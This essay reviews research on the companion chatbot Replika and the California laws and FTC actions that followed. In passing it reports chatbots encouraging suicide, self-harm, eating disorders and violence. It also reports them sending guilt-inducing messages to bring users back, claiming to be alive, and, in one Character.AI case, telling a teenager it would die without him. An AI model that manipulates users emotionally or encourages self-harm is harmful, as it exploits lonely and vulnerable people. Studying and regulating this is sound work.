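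Yuan and colleagues considered a randomised trial neither practical nor ethical, but two psychologists at Princeton ran one with the same app. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported a bigger effect on their social lives, whether good or bad. The researchers did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, so these links are correlations, although they agree with the 2022 paper about who is most affected.

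The most favourable evidence comes from a Stanford survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Almost all of them were lonely, and 30, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. 404 Media reported that the researchers recruited people from a list of the app's users and that Luka later used the results to promote Replika. It also reported that they collected the answers in late 2021, before the upheaval of 2023, and said little about users who blamed Replika for their crises. The survey had no comparison group, and requiring a month of use would have left out anyone who had a bad experience and quit early. The 30 accounts still deserve weight, as do the Reddit posts in which people called Replika a lifeline. The accounts of harm are also people's own explanations of what happened to them, so it would be inconsistent to believe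 only those.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. The trial estimates the effect of three weeks of light use on an average adult who was paid to try Replika. The Reddit comparison spans a year and follows people attached enough to write about "my Replika". Serious harm to a few dependent users would hardly show up in the trial, and neither would large benefits to a few. Its loneliness scale runs from 0 to 60, and if two people in a group of 90 each became 20 points lonelier, the group's average would rise by less than half a point.

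The trial is good evidence that Replika doesn't quickly make most people lonelier, but Laestadius and colleagues never claimed that it did. It provides little evidence about people who already depend on the app. The Reddit comparison covers such people, but its problems with timing make it unclear how much of their distress came from Replika. A more direct test would be to take the app away from a random subset of committed users and see whether they got better or worse. The reactions to the changes in 2020 and 2023 suggest that this could harm them.

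## The study's place in the regulation of companion chatbots

Laestadius and colleagues addressed their recommendations to developers and researchers, and did not ask for a law. Legislators and consumer groups have since tried to regulate companion chatbots, but there is little sign that the paper shaped their efforts. California passed a law on these products in 2025, and neither of the two committee analyses that set out the main arguments over the bill cited the paper. At most, one committee's staff read about its findings in a magazine article.

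### What the researchers asked for

Laestadius and colleagues' sharpest criticism was that Luka seemed to deliberately leave it unclear whether Replika was sentient, which made it harder for users to end the relationship. They cited earlier work on the ethics of mental health chatbots, according to which developers must avoid deception and tell users they are talking to an AI. They also wanted developers to be more open about their products and to take advice on safety from users, ethicists, mental health professionals and engineers.

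Laestadius and colleagues were more hesitant about changes to the app, and asked for research on what ethical obligation, "if any", developers have to preserve access to chatbots that people have formed relationships with. Their hesitation is reasonable, because a company can't run an unprofitable app forever, and a rule against altering companions could stop it from fixing dangerous replies.

The researchers also pointed out that developers profit from emotional dependence because they earn more when people use a chatbot more. If that's right, developers seem to have little reason to follow the recommendations voluntarily. This is an argument for regulation, though the paper doesn't make it.

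In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, which Nature first published in May 2025, Laestadius said that people can have their feelings validated at any hour of the day, and that this carries "an incredible risk of dependency". The 2022 paper focused more on what Replika seemed to want from its users.

The article describes the study mostly accurately but overstates one finding, saying that "many people" found it unsettling when Replika told them it was lonely and missed them. Laestadius and colleagues report that users often described such messages, but they don't count how many disliked them. They also report that the messages made people feel valued, so a rule against such messages would take away something that some users enjoyed.

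### How California's bill changed

California state senator Steve Padilla argued for his bill, SB 243, by citing a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a companion chatbot. One clause in the version of 28 March 2025 was directly relevant to the needy messages in the Reddit posts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Operators would also have had to remind every user that the chatbot was not human, at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. The bill required outside audits and a protocol for users who mentioned suicide or self-harm.

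In *SB 243 (Padilla)* (July 2025), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied the clause on engagement to messages such as "I miss you". They wrote that some chatbots send these messages to inactive users to make them feel guilty and come back, and that this can deepen dependency in lonely people. Laestadius and colleagues had argued much the same, but the staff gave no source for the passage.

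They did cite the Scientific American article three times, for survey figures, research on loneliness among ChatGPT users, and a description of how companion apps work. (They called the ChatGPT research a survey, although the article describes it as a randomised trial.) The article includes the paper's findings about guilt and an anecdote from Claire Boine, a law researcher who received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" two minutes after downloading Replika. The committee's passage may draw on either of these, or on neither.

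TechNet, a technology trade association, and its industry allies opposed the bill. They argued that its definition of a companion chatbot was too broad because it covered general-purpose AI, and asked whether a program that conducts mock interviews would be meeting "a user's social needs". They also objected to the cost of audits and to letting individuals sue over something as trivial as a missed reminder. The committee's staff replied that people form intense attachments to general-purpose assistants too, and gave the example of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. The distress among ChatGPT users when OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month supports the staff's answer.

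The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the clause on engagement restricted speech, so a court would apply strict scrutiny, a constitutional test that requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was "of such a magnitude" as to justify limiting what adults may use. The 2022 paper would have been little help in answering this, because it can't show how common serious harm is.

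The Assembly later removed the clause. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote in *SB 243* (2025) that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill and eliminate the audits, but it did not explain why. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the governor signed it on 13 October.

### What the law covers

The table sets the two versions of SB 243 against the causes of harm in the 2022 paper.

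| Cause of harm | Bill in March 2025 | Law signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies to people in crisis | Protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, with audits | Protocol must also prevent suicide and self-harm content from the chatbot; no audits |
| The chatbot's own distress and demands | Limits on encouraging more use; regular reminders to all users that the chatbot is not human | No limits on encouraging more use; regular reminders only for known minors |
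| Changes made by the company | Nothing | Nothing |

The law deals best with replies to people in crisis. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This improves on the March version, which dealt only with what users expressed. The protocol has to prevent a chatbot from telling someone that it would be good if they killed themselves, as Replika once did. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

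The protocol doesn't have to cover eating disorders or violence, both of which Replika encouraged in the Reddit screenshots. It also doesn't have to cover replies that are merely callous, such as calling a person in crisis "boring".

The reporting rules became weaker too. The March version would have required operators to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. From July 2027 they must instead report how often they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols. The published figures will therefore give some idea of how often chatbots detected a crisis, but will not show how often they made one worse.

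The law does much less to limit the demands a chatbot makes on its users. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. It must always tell users it knows are minors, and give them a reminder every three hours. But most of the users in the 2022 paper knew that Replika was a program, and some still felt guilty about neglecting it. A chatbot could display every required notice and still tell users that it had been lonely all day. The duties towards minors would also rarely apply to Replika, which is officially for adults.

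One possible exception is the law's requirement for a protocol against "suicidal ideation" content, which does not specify whose suicide is meant. The requirement could arguably cover a Replika that told its user it wanted to die, as some did.

Legislators may have left this gap partly because they were concerned with a different danger. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted at length from an MIT Technology Review essay that describes AI companions as endlessly agreeable, letting people take affection without giving any. But the users in the 2022 paper gave a great deal of affection because they believed Replika needed it. Both committees also quoted a message in which a Character.AI chatbot told the Florida teenager, Sewell Setzer III, that it would die if it lost him. The committees treated his case as one of suicide risk and did not discuss how such a message might affect a lonely 14-year-old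 who believed it.

A second California bill, AB 1064, came closer to regulating emotional dependence itself, though only for children. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote the bill. The spring 2025 version would have prohibited human-like companion chatbots likely to cause a child to form an ongoing emotional attachment. Governor Newsom vetoed the final version because he thought its restrictions might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

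Padilla proposed an amendment to his own law, SB 243, in January 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), operators would have to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for users they know to be minors, whereas SB 243 requires only "reasonable measures". TechNet and its allies objected that nobody had yet been able to see how the original law worked. The amendment would not affect a companion's emotional demands or the company's power to change the companion. One letter supporting the amendment mentioned emotional dependence, but it cited a study of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI.

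### The complaint against Luka

On 28 January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Luka for deceptive and unfair practices. In the Tech Justice Law Project's announcement, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, they wrote that the complaint explains how Replika's design features "induce emotional dependence in users" and how its human-like traits deceive people into unhealthy attachments. The 2022 paper makes a similar argument and also uses the term "emotional dependence". But the announcement names no studies, and psychologists had used the term for years, so the wording is weak evidence that the groups took the idea from the paper.

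Chow (2025) reported in TIME's *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that the groups also accused Luka of misrepresenting research and publishing testimonials from people who didn't exist. They alleged that Replika sent users blurred "romantic" images that led to a request for payment, and suggested upgrading at emotionally charged points in a conversation. Encode, one of the three groups, called the app "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". The 2022 paper contains little about sales tactics beyond the move of free features into Pro.

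Chow's article links to the paper only for reports that Replika encouraged suicide, eating disorders, self-harm or violence, or claimed to be suicidal itself. The paper does include those reports, but its main subject is emotional dependence. Chow doesn't mention this, although the article is also about emotional dependence. Chow also writes that for some users companion bots can seem like near-ideal partners "without their own wants or needs". Some users in the study felt instead that Replika did have needs, and felt guilty about leaving it alone.

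The paper could support the complaint on one point, because users reported that Replika called itself "real" and "alive". But the posts end in April 2021, and the FTC would presumably want evidence about the current app. The farewell tests by De Freitas and colleagues are more recent and easier to repeat.

Chow thought it was unclear how the FTC would respond under its new chair, Andrew Ferguson. In 2024 Ferguson had written that regulators should not sort people's emotional responses into permitted and prohibited ones, a view unfavorable to a complaint about emotional dependence. The FTC had announced no action against Luka by March 2026.

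The FTC opened a wider inquiry in September 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the commissioners voted unanimously to order seven companies to disclose how they profit from AI companions and what they do to protect minors. The FTC also asked how companies test for negative effects before and after release. Luka was not one of the seven. The answers could provide some of the transparency that Laestadius and colleagues had asked for, although the FTC's stated purpose was to protect children and the 2022 paper was about users in general.

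### A proposal to limit changes to companions

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a policy framework for governing relationships between people and AI. It cites the paper directly and fairly summarises it as finding emotional dependence that resembles dysfunctional human relationships. It is less reliable on the complaint against Luka, which it dates to late 2023.

The proposal uses Luka's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as a test case. Under the proposal, Luka would have had to monitor vulnerable users for emotional dependence and tell users that the app was designed to produce attachment. It would also have had to offer support before altering a companion's personality, and there would have been limits on making such changes without the user's consent. This goes further than the 2022 paper, in which Laestadius and colleagues only asked whether developers have any such obligations.

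Warning people in advance may not help much, though it seems easy to justify. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users had a few days' notice and time to say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, heard from dozens of them and told Nature that they still expressed "deep grief".

Requiring consent is harder to defend, because Luka could hardly have waited for each user to agree before stopping Replika's unwanted sexual advances. An exception for safety would solve that problem, but Luka could then have used it to justify its 2023 removal of erotic role-play for everyone.
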